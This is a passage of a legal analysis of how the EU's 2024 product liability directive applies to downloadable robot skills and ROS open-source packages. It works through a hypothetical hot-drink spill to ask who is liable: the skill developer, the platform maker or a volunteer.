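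So if "carry hot drinks" is a recorded motion and a court decides that recorded motions are not software, the two-person firm's liability could depend on how the skill reached the robot. If the platform maker approved the skill for its own store, the firm can be strictly liable as the maker of a component. If the owner sideloaded the same file without the platform maker's agreement, the firm may escape strict liability, and the neighbour would have to prove negligence. This result is strange, because nobody else has checked a sideloaded skill, and it is another reason to treat any file that a robot executes as software.

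### Skills that run on a server

"Carry hot drinks" might run on the firm's server instead of on the robot, receiving the robot's camera images and sending back motion commands. Under recital 13, software that a firm supplies as an online service is a product, but under recital 17 the directive does not apply to services as such. The distinction matters because so much software is now sold by subscription.

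The European Law Institute, an independent organisation of legal scholars and practitioners, proposes a test for separating products from services in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). The paper is mainly about chatbots and social media, but its test also works for robots. Software is a product if the provider makes it available to customers as a tool, but customers are receiving a service if the provider itself uses the software to deliver something to them. An owner who tells the robot to bring tea is using a tool, even though the software runs on a distant server. A company whose employees steer the robot by remote control through every handover is providing a service. The institute calls its test tentative and expects the Court of Justice to settle the question.

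The neighbour might still have a claim even if the remote control is classed as a service. The institute points to Veedfald, a 2001 judgment about a defective liquid produced by one hospital and used to treat a patient at another run by the same municipality. The liquid was a product even though it was used in medical treatment, which is a service. Similarly, the company could be liable as the manufacturer of steering software that it wrote for its own employees. The institute leaves open whether a court can separate software from a service as cleanly as it can separate a liquid from an operation.

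The directive also covers "related services", which are digital services so closely tied to a product that it could not perform one of its functions without them. Recital 17's examples are traffic data for a navigation system, a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, and a voice assistant that controls other products. A related service is a component, so as long as the service was within the platform maker's control, the neighbour's claim does not depend on whether it is also a product.

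A skill developer could object that carrying tea was never one of the robot's functions, because the robot could not do it when it left the factory. If the service disappeared, the robot would still do everything its maker had promised. The objection is weaker for a general-purpose robot than for a fridge, since people buy the robot to add functions to it. The voice assistant in the recital also gives products an ability they may not have had by themselves.

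Internet access is not a related service, so the neighbour has no claim under the directive against the broadband company if the connection drops while the robot is handing over the mug. But under recital 17, a product that depends on the internet can be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its connection, so a hot-drinks skill that runs on a server needs a way to finish or stop safely offline.

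Some commentators would treat far more AI as a service. *AI as product vs AI as service*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an AI system's results depend heavily on its data, its surroundings and the expertise of the people who set it up. Service liability, which requires the provider to exercise proper care and competence, might therefore fit better. A robot's results do depend on such conditions, since a policy trained only on white mugs in bright kitchens may do badly elsewhere. But the EU has already decided that AI systems are software and that software is a product, so this is an argument for changing the law. Differences between kitchens still matter when a court decides whether a skill was defective, because the court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the skill.

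### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer is any person or company that develops or produces a product, has someone else design or produce it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. The two-person firm developed "carry hot drinks", so it is the skill's manufacturer regardless of its size.

Suppose a tea company pays the firm to write the skill and releases it as its own branded "perfect cup" app. The tea company is then also a manufacturer, even if none of its employees has ever worked with a robot. According to recital 36, someone who puts their name on a product gives the impression of having helped make it or of taking responsibility for it. The same applies to a company that lets another firm use its name. This helps the neighbour because the tea company is more likely than the firm to be able to pay the 60,000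 euros.

The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes people who develop a product for their own use. An owner who trains a tea-carrying skill at home and never shares it is a manufacturer, but is not liable under the directive. Manufacturers are exempt if they prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and both require commercial activity. A café that trains the same skill to serve its customers puts it into service commercially, so a scalded customer could hold the café liable as a manufacturer.

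A skill can be supplied commercially even if it is free, as when a company gives it away to promote its other products. A hobbyist who shares a skill for fun generally does not supply it commercially. Free and open-source software has a separate exemption.

Tools that write skills automatically make the manufacturer harder to identify. With LimX's tool for filmed dances, the owner chooses the movements and the software does the training. An owner who then sells the dance is the obvious manufacturer of the skill. But the training tool is also software, and it may be defective if it regularly produces dances that make robots fall over.

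### Which harms count

Under the directive, people but not companies can claim compensation for death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The neighbour's medical bills and lost earnings are plainly covered. Pain is covered only as far as national law allows compensation for it, so the same scald may bring more compensation in one country than in another. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, expect this difference to influence where injured people choose to sue.

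Psychological injury counts only if it is medically recognised, so a parent whose baby-monitor skill fails could have a claim for a diagnosed trauma but not for ordinary distress. The directive does not cover financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. If a skill secretly sends pictures of the living room to its developer, the people in the pictures have to rely on data protection law.

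The tea may also have ruined the sofa and a laptop. The owner can claim for each unless it is used only for work. Under Austria's existing law, the injured person bears the first 500 euros of property damage, but Januschewsky notes that the new rules remove this deduction. The owner can also claim for lost family photos if recovering them costs money, but not if there is a free backup. Lost work files are excluded, even if the owner also used them privately.

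Sideloading can help the owner when the robot itself is damaged. Suppose a faulty dance makes the robot fall and break its arm. If the dance was a component within the platform maker's control, the directive excludes the damage to the robot, and the owner has to rely on the contract of sale or other national law. If the dance was outside that control and counts as a product, the directive treats the robot like any other property damaged by a defective product, and the skill developer may owe the price of a new arm or a new robot.

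### A 2026 robot with a 2027 skill

As first published, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive covered those that reached it before that date. Neither covered products that reached the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the starting date to "after 8 December 2026".

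Which directive applies depends on when the product was first supplied on the EU market, which may be well before the owner buys it. A robot that an importer delivers to a shop in November 2026 comes under the 1985 directive even if the owner takes it home in January 2027. If the two-person firm first releases the "carry hot drinks" skill in March 2027, the skill comes under the new directive, and the accident involves both sets of rules.

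This split would give the neighbour less favourable rules against the platform maker, which can pay, than against the small firm, which may have no money. The new directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and, in some situations, presume that a product was defective. The 1985 directive has no such provisions. It also lets the platform maker defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on the market, which is a useful defence here because the skill arrived four months later. Claims under the 1985 directive expire ten years after a product reaches the market, so courts may face such mixed cases for accidents as late as 2036.

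The date of a skill can be uncertain too. If the firm released its skill in November 2026 and the owner downloaded it the following February, a court could date the skill from its release or treat the download as a new copy with its own date. The directive does not settle this. A small bug fix does not change a product's date, but when an update changes a product so much that the law treats it as a new one, recital 40 sets the new product's date at the moment of the change.

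### Which countries are ready

A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and the neighbour would sue under the resulting national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many states will miss it. Lanphear and colleagues reviewed all 27 states in late summer and found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany has since joined them, according to Januschewsky, with an act that its parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November, but on 4 December there was still no government bill.

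| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| New law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No publicly known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Except for Germany and Austria, the table shows where each state stood in late summer, and some have probably made progress since. The Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament then and expected to adopt them in the autumn.

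The European Commission can take legal action against states that miss a directive's deadline, starting with a letter of formal notice that gives the government two months to reply. The Commission sent a batch of these letters over other directives in September, as The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports. This process puts pressure on governments but does not pay for injured people's medical treatment.

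Under the Court of Justice's settled case law, an injured person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and a state that transposes the directive late may have to compensate people who lose out. Austrian courts have little room to interpret, because the product liability act of 1988 defines a product as a tangible movable thing, and a downloaded skill is hard to describe as tangible. If Austria's new law comes late and does not apply retroactively, a neighbour scalded in Salzburg in January may have to prove that the skill developer was careless, which a neighbour scalded just across the German border in Freilassing would not have to do.

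## Open-source skills and the ROS ecosystem

The two-person firm probably did not write all of the "carry hot drinks" skill itself. Software that plans an arm's path, reads a depth camera or steers a robot around a sofa is available for free, and a small firm would need years to write its own. Much of this software comes from the open-source project ROS, and volunteers wrote some of it. If the mug tipped because of a mistake in a volunteer's path planner, the neighbour needs to know who is liable for software that was given away.

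The *2025 ROS Metrics Report* from Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, counts 984 million package downloads in 2025, 85% more than in 2024, and 1,579 companies that work with ROS. It also lists 34,614 installable packages, but probably counts a package separately for each version of ROS. *The Walking Packages* (Freitas, Phifer and Fronchetti, 2026) found 2,660 different packages in the three versions of ROS 2 still supported in March.

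### How a package gets into ROS

A package is a folder of robot software with a manifest, a short file that gives the package's name, version, maintainer and licence and lists the other packages it needs. A distribution is a set of packages released for the same version of ROS, so that people can install them together. Anyone can offer a package for a distribution by following the steps in ROS's *Index Your Packages*. The author puts the source code in a public repository, chooses an approved open-source licence, picks a name that follows the naming rules, and asks the distribution's maintainers to add the package to its list.

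According to ROS's instructions for contributors, a reviewer then checks that the source code is public, that the licence is open-source and appears in the right files, and that the repository contains a ROS package. The reviewer doesn't have to read the code or run it, so a package that makes a robot swing a full mug at 2 metres per second can pass if it meets these requirements.

Updates get even less review. According to a 2024 copy of ROS's review guidelines, reviewers should merge a new version of an existing package "without further review" unless the distribution is frozen just before a release. A package could therefore be accepted as a harmless camera driver and start moving a robot's arm in its next version.

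After the review, ROS's servers try to build the package to check that the packages it depends on are available and that the code compiles. According to ROS's *First Time Release*, the review usually takes one or two days, the package appears in a testing repository one or two days later, and releases to all users happen every two to four weeks. People can look for faults during the wait, but nobody is obliged to.

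The maintainers hold the core of ROS, such as the code that passes messages between programs, to a much stricter standard than community packages. ROS's *Core maintainer guide* requires reviewers to check that the code is correct and that every new feature has tests, and a maintainer other than the author must approve each change. But a skill that moves an arm probably also depends on community packages, which can enter ROS without such a review.

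### Quality levels and licences

Open Robotics' *Package Quality Categories* (REP 2004) defines five quality levels to help users judge a package. Level 1 is for packages that working products need. Its requirements include peer review of every change, tests that cover all documented features, and a policy for handling security holes. Level 2 covers solid packages that only some products use, such as Navigation2, which steers mobile robots. Level 3 is for development tools, and Level 4 is for demonstrations and experiments. Level 5 is the default for everything else.

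Maintainers choose their packages' quality levels themselves, and there is "no enforcement or checking of these claims". A user who disagrees with a level can raise it with the maintainer. Some maintainers are careful about what they claim. ROS's *rcl Quality Declaration* claims Level 1 for a core library only when it runs with message-passing software of the same level, and the declaration for rmf_traffic_ros2, a package for coordinating robot traffic, claims only Level 4. A firm that built a self-declared Level 4 package into a household robot without further testing would have trouble convincing a court that it had been careful.

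A package could meet every Level 1 requirement and still be unsafe for carrying tea. A path planner, for example, could tilt a full mug. The levels cover how people develop and maintain the software, and include no test of what a robot does near a person.

Most core ROS packages use the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the software "as is", without warranties of any kind, and excludes the authors' liability as far as the law allows. The BSD and MIT licences, which are also common in robotics, have similar clauses. The Apache licence lets a company that passes the software on sell its own warranty, even for code written by volunteers, but the company must act only on its own behalf and cover any resulting claims against the original authors.

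### Faults between packages

Many faults in ROS software arise from interactions between packages. Older studies of this problem mostly concern ROS 1, which has since fallen to less than a tenth of ROS downloads. A typical package then depended on about nine others, according to *It Takes a Village to Build a Robot*, a 2019 talk by Kolak, Timperley and colleagues. In the full study of the same name a year later, Kolak, Afzal and colleagues examined about 230,000 packages on GitHub and found that 82% relied only on packages from a few core groups. This is reassuring because more people use and check those packages. However, only 1.8% of dependencies in the ROS distribution they studied specified a version. For the rest, the installer fetched the latest version, so a skill could run with different code a day after passing its tests.

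Fischer-Nielsen, Fu and colleagues, in *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs* (2020), studied faults that occur when a program needs a missing file or library. They estimated that about 15% of all ROS bug reports concerned such faults, and analysed 78 of them in detail. In one, the driver for a popular family of robot arms needed a library that its manifest did not list. Developers can easily miss this kind of mistake because they already have the library installed, but the program may fail to start on a user's computer. A failure at startup is annoying but harmless. In languages such as Python, however, the program may start normally and fail only when it first needs the missing file, by which time the robot could be holding a mug.

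*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers faults in how working parts interact. It examines 121 such bugs, chosen at random from 364 found in ten active projects. In about 19% of them, developers had connected programs wrongly, for example by subscribing to a channel with a misspelled name. In one case, pressing cancel crashed the robot's control software, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle. The study includes only bugs that somebody reported and fixed, so it can show how interactions fail but not how often.

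Someone also has to be available to make the fix. Freitas and colleagues followed 810 repositories containing 2,250 packages and counted a repository as inactive after 180 days without recorded activity. They estimate that 77% of repositories are still active five years after creation. The figure is 40% for those with three or fewer contributors and over 99% for those with more than 18. The sample excludes packages that had already dropped out of the supported versions of ROS, so the true survival rates are probably lower. An inactive package may simply be finished, but if someone later finds a fault in it, there may be nobody to report it to.

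Compared with other repositories, those that belong to an organisation had about half the risk of becoming inactive. Lone volunteers, whom the law is most likely to exempt from liability, are therefore also more likely to leave their packages unmaintained.

AI coding agents could take over some of the repairs. *Robo-SWE* (Haratian, Ansari et al., 2026) tested them on 236 real bug reports and feature requests, 103 of them in ROS 2, from 28 robotics projects. Each agent received the original report and the code as it was before the developers solved the problem, and hidden tests checked its solution. On the ROS 2 tasks, the five main setups solved between 40% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 51% (GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort). Across all tasks, an average attempt cost between 10 cents and $1.24. At that price, repairing an abandoned package is much more feasible than it used to be, but somebody still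 has to check the result on a robot, because the tests only cover the software.

The test results also depended on how busy the computer was. When Haratian and colleagues graded 14 tasks at once on a machine with 12 processor cores, the developers' own solution failed on 15 of the ROS 2 tasks. Eleven of these passed when the machine was not busy. A home robot running several skills at once may also have a busy computer, so a firm that tests its skill alone on an idle robot could miss the same kind of fault.

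### How a firm can vouch for free code

A firm that sells a product built with ROS packages normally starts by pinning their versions, which means recording the exact version of each package it has tested and shipping only those. A stricter method is to identify the software by a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the files, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Haratian and colleagues pinned the ROS software for their tests this way.

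Pinning a version doesn't help if that version disappears. Haratian and colleagues had to drop one task because a supplier had withdrawn a pinned component. Under the ROS review guidelines, when a maintainer removes a package from a distribution, users can no longer install any version of it from there. A careful firm therefore keeps its own copy of everything it ships.

Pinning also preserves every mistake in the chosen version. The firm has to watch for corrections, decide which to adopt, and test again after each one. If the package's author no longer maintains it, the firm must write the corrections itself. Under the European Union's product liability directive, a manufacturer that can still update its product cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when sold if the defect comes from a missing safety update. The two-person firm therefore has a continuing obligation to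 maintain any abandoned path planner it uses.

A few companies sell certified derivatives, which are versions of open-source software that an outside body has assessed against a safety standard. Apex.AI developed a version of ROS 2 for vehicles that the testing company TÜV Nord certified under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The certificate doesn't cover software that customers run on top of that version. A robot maker could buy a certified message system and still install a path planner that makes the robot tip mugs. The maker would then have to test the planner on its own robot, with full mugs and with other skills running.

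### The volunteer is exempt, the firm is not

The European Union directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. According to recital 14, this exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds such software into a product and sells it can be liable for defects in the software, but the software's author cannot.

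If "carry hot drinks" spills a drink because of a bug in a volunteer's path planner, the neighbour can claim the full 60,000 euros from the two-person firm, even though the firm neither wrote the faulty code nor knew about it. The firm is unlikely to recover the money from the volunteer, who is not liable under the directive and whose licence excludes liability to those who use the code.

For code inside a commercial product, the exemption puts liability on the right party, although this is hard on a small firm that cannot read every line of the packages it depends on. The firm is better able to prevent the accident than the volunteer. A volunteer who wrote a general path planner does not know that someone is using it to hand hot tea to visitors, and cannot test it on a robot they have never seen. The firm chose the planner, knew the task, could test the robot with a full mug, and can use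 sales revenue to pay for tests or insurance.

The exemption covers software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. The more sensible reading applies it to each party separately, so a volunteer's exemption does not pass to a company that makes money from the same software. Read literally, the "or" might exempt the volunteer's software even when a company supplies it for profit. Recital 15 makes this reading unlikely, since a company could otherwise escape liability by building its products from volunteers' code.

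### When a free skill is commercial

Suppose a hobbyist writes the "carry hot drinks" skill, publishes the code under the Apache licence and asks for nothing in return. This is the clearest case for the exemption. Under Recital 14, writing open-source software, contributing to it or uploading it to an open repository does not count as putting it on the market, unless that happens in the course of a commercial activity. The hobbyist is therefore not strictly liable, even if 10,000 people install the skill.

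A skill does not qualify for this exemption just because it is free of charge. Recital 14 describes software that anyone may run, study, change and redistribute. That excludes skills with secret code and skills whose licences forbid commercial use, as one project's licence does in Haratian and colleagues' dataset. Licences that would ban certain uses of robots raise the same problem. Learned skills are harder to classify, because it is unclear whether publishing the weights without the training code and data counts as sharing the source. A hobbyist outside the exemption can still avoid liability, but must prove that the supply was not commercial.

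Recital 14 also treats a skill supplied without charge as commercial if the developer receives personal data in exchange, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A skill is commercial, for example, if it requires the owner to share video of the living room, which the developer then sells to advertisers. Sending the developer an error report with the owner's name, used only to close a security hole, does not by itself make a skill commercial.

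A developer who collects video of spills to make the skill spill less falls between these two cases. Preventing burns is not obviously a security purpose, and it is certainly not compatibility. If owners have to share the video to get the skill, a hobbyist who learns from accidents could lose the exemption that one who ignores them would keep. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this. The developer can avoid the problem by making the upload optional, since the skill is then not supplied in exchange for the data, or by cropping the video so that nobody is identifiable.

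With a tip jar, the owner gets the skill whether or not they pay, so a tip is not a price. The product liability directive does not mention donations. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, has a similar test for commercial activity, and its recitals do cover donations. They do not treat donations as commercial if the developer has no intention of making a profit, but donations that exceed the costs of the software can count. A court applying the directive does not have to follow these recitals, though they are a reasonable guide. By this measure, a developer could safely accept a few euros a month towards a replacement gripper, but not a salary.

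A revenue share is different because the developer earns money by supplying the skill, even if the owner pays only a subscription to the store. A court would very probably call that commercial. The directive doesn't exempt developers below a minimum income, so a hobbyist who earns 12 euros a month from the store could owe the neighbour 60,000 euros. The hobbyist should find out what insurance costs before accepting the money.

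A company that sells robots may also host free apps for them, as Hugging Face does for Reachy Mini. Recital 26 treats products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial. By the same reasoning, a free app is commercial if the company publishes it itself to make the robot more attractive to buyers, and so is a free driver that a robot maker publishes for its own arms.

An outsider who uploads an app to the same store for fun should keep the exemption, because using a company's store does not make the outsider a business. The company cannot rely on the exemption for its own part in supplying the app. How much it is liable for depends on its control over the robot and on what it does as a store.

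### When nobody is strictly liable

Now suppose the owner gets the hobbyist's package from a public repository instead of the store, copies it onto the robot and runs it. The skill makes the robot tip the mug over the neighbour, even though the robot itself works exactly as its maker promised.

The hobbyist is exempt, and because no firm has built the package into a product, the neighbour has nobody else to claim from under recital 15. According to recital 18, the platform maker does not consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to connect one, so keeping a robot open does not make its maker liable for everything people put on it. The repository is probably not liable either, because making such software available there does not normally count as putting it on the market. The owner is not strictly liable, because they only used the skill at home.

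The neighbour can still try to show that the robot was defective too, for example because its safety layer should have slowed the arm near a person. This will be hard to show if the speed was reasonable for an empty mug. The neighbour may now receive nothing for the burn, whereas if a firm had sold the skill, they would have received 60,000 euros without having to prove carelessness.

The neighbour is left with a negligence claim under national law. They could argue that the owner should have tried the skill with cold water before using it on a guest. This argument is fairly strong, particularly if the package came with a warning that it was experimental. To succeed against the hobbyist, the neighbour would have to show what a careful volunteer would have done. It looks careless to publish a skill for hot drinks without ever trying it with a full mug, but not to fail to foresee how it would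 behave on a different robot with a different gripper.

The hobbyist cannot rely on the licence's exclusion of liability against the neighbour, because the neighbour never agreed to it. The owner accepted the licence's terms in return for permission to copy and run the code, but could not give up the neighbour's rights by doing so. In any case, the Apache licence excludes the authors' liability only towards "You", which it defines as the person or organisation using the licence, so the exclusion does not cover the neighbour's claim.

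The disclaimer matters more if the tea scalds the owner, who did accept the terms. In a negligence claim against the hobbyist, a national court would have to decide whether the disclaimer can exclude liability for personal injury. But if a commercial developer is liable under the directive, no contract can exclude that liability towards an injured person.

National law can also treat the two victims differently even without a disclaimer. In Germany, someone who gives a gift is generally liable to the recipient only for intent or gross negligence, and German lawyers commonly treat free open-source software as a gift. The neighbour received no gift, so the hobbyist would be liable to the neighbour for ordinary carelessness too.

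Winning such a claim does not guarantee payment, as a hobbyist may have no more money than the two-person firm and no insurance that covers published software. Article 8(5) allows member states to use existing sectoral compensation schemes, or set up new ones, for victims who get nothing because nobody is liable under the directive or because those liable are insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money. A levy on robot sales could fund one for harm caused by skills that owners install themselves. The directive does not require countries to have such a scheme.

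## When the platform maker answers for someone else's skill

If the two-person firm has no money, the neighbour's chance of recovering the 60,000 euros depends on whether the platform maker is also liable. The platform maker did not write "carry hot drinks" and may never have seen it run, but under the EU directive it can still owe the whole sum if the skill was defective and reached the robot within the platform maker's control.

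In this example, the fault lies entirely in the skill, which swings a full mug too fast, and the robot is otherwise as safe as people are entitled to expect. (A robot with an inadequate safety layer can itself be defective, wherever the skill came from.) The firm sells the skill, and both products reached the EU market after 8 December 2026. No court has applied the new rules yet, so every answer here is a prediction.

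### What counts as control

Article 4(5) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines "manufacturer's control" in two parts. One covers acts in which the manufacturer adds, connects or supplies a component or modifies the product, or "authorises or consents to" someone else doing so. The other covers the manufacturer's continuing "ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through another company. No "and" or "or" joins the two parts, and lawyers disagree about how they relate.

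Under Article 8(1), a product's manufacturer is liable for "any damage caused by a defective component" if the component became part of the product, or was connected to it, within the manufacturer's control. The component's maker is also liable, so the neighbour can claim the full amount from either company. As a component maker, the skill's developer has a special defence if the defect comes from the robot's design or the platform maker's instructions, such as a handover speed prescribed in the developer guide.

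Control also determines whether the platform maker can use what would otherwise be its best defence, that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, whether software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification.

Wagner's *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024) traces these rules to the principle that liability should follow control over the risk. The driver controls how an ordinary car moves, but the manufacturer's software controls a self-driving car, so the manufacturer should bear more of the cost of accidents. The principle is harder to apply to an open robot because the owner chooses the skill, the developer writes it and the platform maker decides what the skill may command.

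Many platform makers are Chinese, and a scalded neighbour would find it hard to sue in Shenzhen. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too. The directive's sentence about damage from components mentions only the manufacturer, but Wagner argues that importers and representatives must also answer for components. On that reading, an importer in Hamburg could owe the neighbour 60,000 euros for harm caused by a skill that the manufacturer accepted into its store a year after the importer delivered the robot.

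### The television and the open socket

As with the hobbyist's package, making a connection technically possible does not amount to consent. Under recital 18, neither does recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. Without these limits, any company that put a standard socket on its product could be liable for whatever people plugged into it.

Recital 50 gives a contrasting example. A company presents its smart television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website after the purchase. If the app is defective and causes damage, the television's manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer, because it presented the app as part of what it was selling.

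A robot advertised as "serves tea with the free carry hot drinks skill" would be like the television, even if the owner had to download the skill from the two-person firm's own website. A support page that recommends three brands of skills would be a different case. An advertisement that shows the robot serving tea, with small print about skills sold separately, is harder to classify, but it is probably like the television because the manufacturer is using the skill to sell the robot.

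### Why a skill from the maker's own store is probably within its control

In the neighbour's case, the platform maker promised nothing about tea, and the owner found the skill by browsing the store. The argument for holding the platform maker liable has four steps, each open to challenge: the skill is a component of the robot, the platform maker supplied it or consented to its supply, the defective skill made the robot unsafe, and the skill's late arrival is no defence.

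The definition of a component includes anything "inter-connected with" a product, which seems to cover a skill running on a robot. A platform maker could object that the skill merely runs on the robot, as a film plays on a television without becoming part of it. But the video app in recital 50 also merely runs on the television, and a skill that moves the robot's arms is much more closely connected to the robot's safety than a film is to a television's.

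Consent is the more contested step. The platform maker could argue that its store only makes connection possible, which does not count as consent under recital 18. But a company that runs a store also accepts the developer's upload, displays the skill to owners, delivers the file and provides the software that installs it. That looks like supplying the component, and a manufacturer that supplies a component itself has control without any need for consent. If the platform maker replies that the developer is the real supplier and the store only an intermediary, it has still authorised the developer to supply the skill through the store.

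The platform maker could also argue that it cannot consent to a skill it has never heard of. Wagner describes the required connection as one made with the manufacturer's "knowledge and consent", and a company whose store accepts thousands of uploads automatically may know very little about any of them. But people can consent in advance to a whole class of things. A host who tells guests to help themselves to anything in the fridge has consented to their eating the cheese, even if the host has forgotten it is there.

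Presenting a particular skill as part of the robot is enough for control under Recital 18, but not necessary. The television manufacturer had presented the app as part of its product, so a platform maker that made no such presentation could argue that the example does not cover it. But the recital's other example is a smart home appliance manufacturer that consents to another company's software updates, and that manufacturer need not have presented anything to buyers. Makers of general-purpose robots also tend to advertise the store itself as a reason to buy the robot.

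An unsafe skill may make the robot itself defective. The argument for this is stronger when the manufacturer delivers the skill than when the robot runs unknown code at the owner's request, because people may not be entitled to expect every stranger's skill to be safe. People who sit next to a robot also judge the safety of the whole machine. If it spills tea in a visitor's lap, the visitor is unlikely to think that the robot was safe and only its software was unsafe.

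The platform maker's remaining argument, that the skill arrived long after the sale, fails under Article 11(2) once the skill is within its control. A court would therefore very probably hold the platform maker liable for an approved skill from its own store. The platform maker could try to avoid this by stating in its terms of use that it does not consent to any third-party skill. That term could not exclude the neighbour's claim, and the platform maker would have trouble persuading a judge that it did not consent to a skill it delivered and installed.

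Branding can also make the platform maker liable. If it sells the two-person firm's skill under its own name, it counts as a manufacturer of the skill, whether or not it controls the robot. The Court of Justice widened this rule in a case about the car distributor Ford Italia, holding that a supplier can count as the manufacturer if its name matches the brand on the product, even if it did not put the brand there. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The Product Supplier as a "Producer" under the EU Product Liability Directive* warns that the ruling could matter for companies that pass on software and share a name or brand with its developer. It could also matter for a robot maker's separate store company that trades under the robot's name.

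The answer is less clear for a store that another company runs, such as OpenMind's, which serves robots from ten manufacturers. A manufacturer that signs up as a partner, or ships its robots with the store already installed, has authorised the store to supply components. If an independent store supports a robot because the robot's interface is public, the manufacturer has done nothing beyond what recital 18 allows.

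### Is the power to send updates enough?

The platform maker does not consent to a sideloaded skill, but it can still send updates to nearly every connected robot. If that power alone counted as control, the platform maker would answer for any program an owner installed.

Schmidt-Kessel, a law professor in Bayreuth who advised the German parliament on its product liability bill in April 2026, comes close to accepting this. On this view, a manufacturer that can update its product loses the later-defect defence for any fault caused by software, even software it did not agree to, because it can remove faults that others introduced. Schmidt-Kessel compares the update channel to a digital leash, which keeps the manufacturer responsible for as long as it controls that channel.

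That is persuasive if the platform maker has read several reports of scalds and could block the skill on every robot overnight. It is much less persuasive for the first accident with a skill the platform maker has never heard of. An update channel lets a company change a robot's software, but the company may still not know what owners have installed or what is wrong with it.

The German government took a narrower view in the official reasons for its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A product's manufacturer is liable for a component that it added itself or that someone else added with its agreement. Without that agreement, only the component's maker can be liable. Under the bill, the power to send updates instead determines the date as of which a court judges the product's safety. As long as the manufacturer can update the robot, that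 date is the date of the accident, so the manufacturer has to keep up with new safety requirements.

The bill's wording does not fully match these reasons. One clause, on which Schmidt-Kessel relies, removes the later-defect defence whenever software caused the defect and the manufacturer can update the product. It does not mention agreement. The clause and the reasons can still be reconciled, because losing a defence does not by itself make a company liable. The neighbour must first show that the platform maker is responsible for the defect, which depends on the rule on components.

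The narrower view is better. Under recital 50, software is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it, authorised it or otherwise consented to its supply. On the broader view, recital 18 would protect hardly any manufacturer of a connected product, although it was written with such products in mind. Schmidt-Kessel also accepts that a manufacturer is not liable for a third party's related service if the manufacturer never agreed to it. The platform maker's liability could then change if the two-person firm moved the same skill from its server onto the robot, and that difference is hard to justify to someone with a burn.

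The German bill translates "consent" as *Einverständnis*, an ordinary word for agreement, because the German terms closest to the directive's refer only to formal legal transactions. In *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), its comments on an earlier draft, the digital industry association Bitkom objected that *Einverständnis* is not a legal term and asked for the directive's own wording in the clause on modifications. The government kept *Einverständnis*. The choice could matter if a platform maker never approves a popular skill but its support staff help owners install it. That looks like agreement, though no one has formally authorised anything. German courts must follow the directive whichever word the statute uses. Under recital 18 mere silence is not consent, but helping an owner install a skill is more than silence.

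### The same skill by six routes

The table applies the narrower view to the scalding, with the same defective skill each time.

| How "carry hot drinks" reached the robot | Is the platform maker liable for the skill's defect? | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Preinstalled at the factory | Yes | Almost certain |
| From the platform maker's store, after approval | Yes | Very likely |
| From the platform maker's store, listed without review | Yes | Likely |
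| Sideloaded through a setting that the platform maker provides | No | Likely |
| Loaded in developer mode, using the platform maker's kit | No, unless the platform maker supported this skill | Likely, but depends on the facts |
| Installed after the owner broke the platform maker's software lock | No | Very likely |

The platform maker answers for a preinstalled skill just as it does for a motor bought from a supplier. Its liability is less certain for a skill listed without review than for one it approved, because a court might decide that a fully automatic store only makes it technically possible to install skills. That view would let a company reduce its liability by not checking what it distributes, which is a good reason to expect courts to reject it. Whether reviewing skills exposes the platform maker to further claims is a separate question.

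Sideloading through a setting such as "allow skills from other sources" is close to the situation recital 18 describes, because the setting makes installation possible and does not prohibit it. A warning beside the setting would make it even clearer that the platform maker has not consented, but the platform maker can rely on the recital without one.

In developer mode, the platform maker often provides more help. Unitree publishes the kit that owners of a G1 install before they add Hugging Face's LeRobot. Publishing the kit does not make Unitree liable for a walk that an owner then trains, but Unitree would be liable if the kit turned a correct command into a wrong one, because the kit is its own software. A platform maker can also become involved in a particular skill. EngineAI, for instance, is investing in partners that develop commercial applications for its robots. Investment alone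 may not amount to consent to the skill's connection with the robot, but a maker that pays for a skill, helps test it on its robots and announces it to customers can hardly deny having consented.

An owner who breaks a lock acts against the platform maker's express wishes. If breaking the lock also cuts the robot off from updates, the platform maker has no control over it, even on Schmidt-Kessel's view. The neighbour might still argue that a lock this easy to break was a security defect in the robot.

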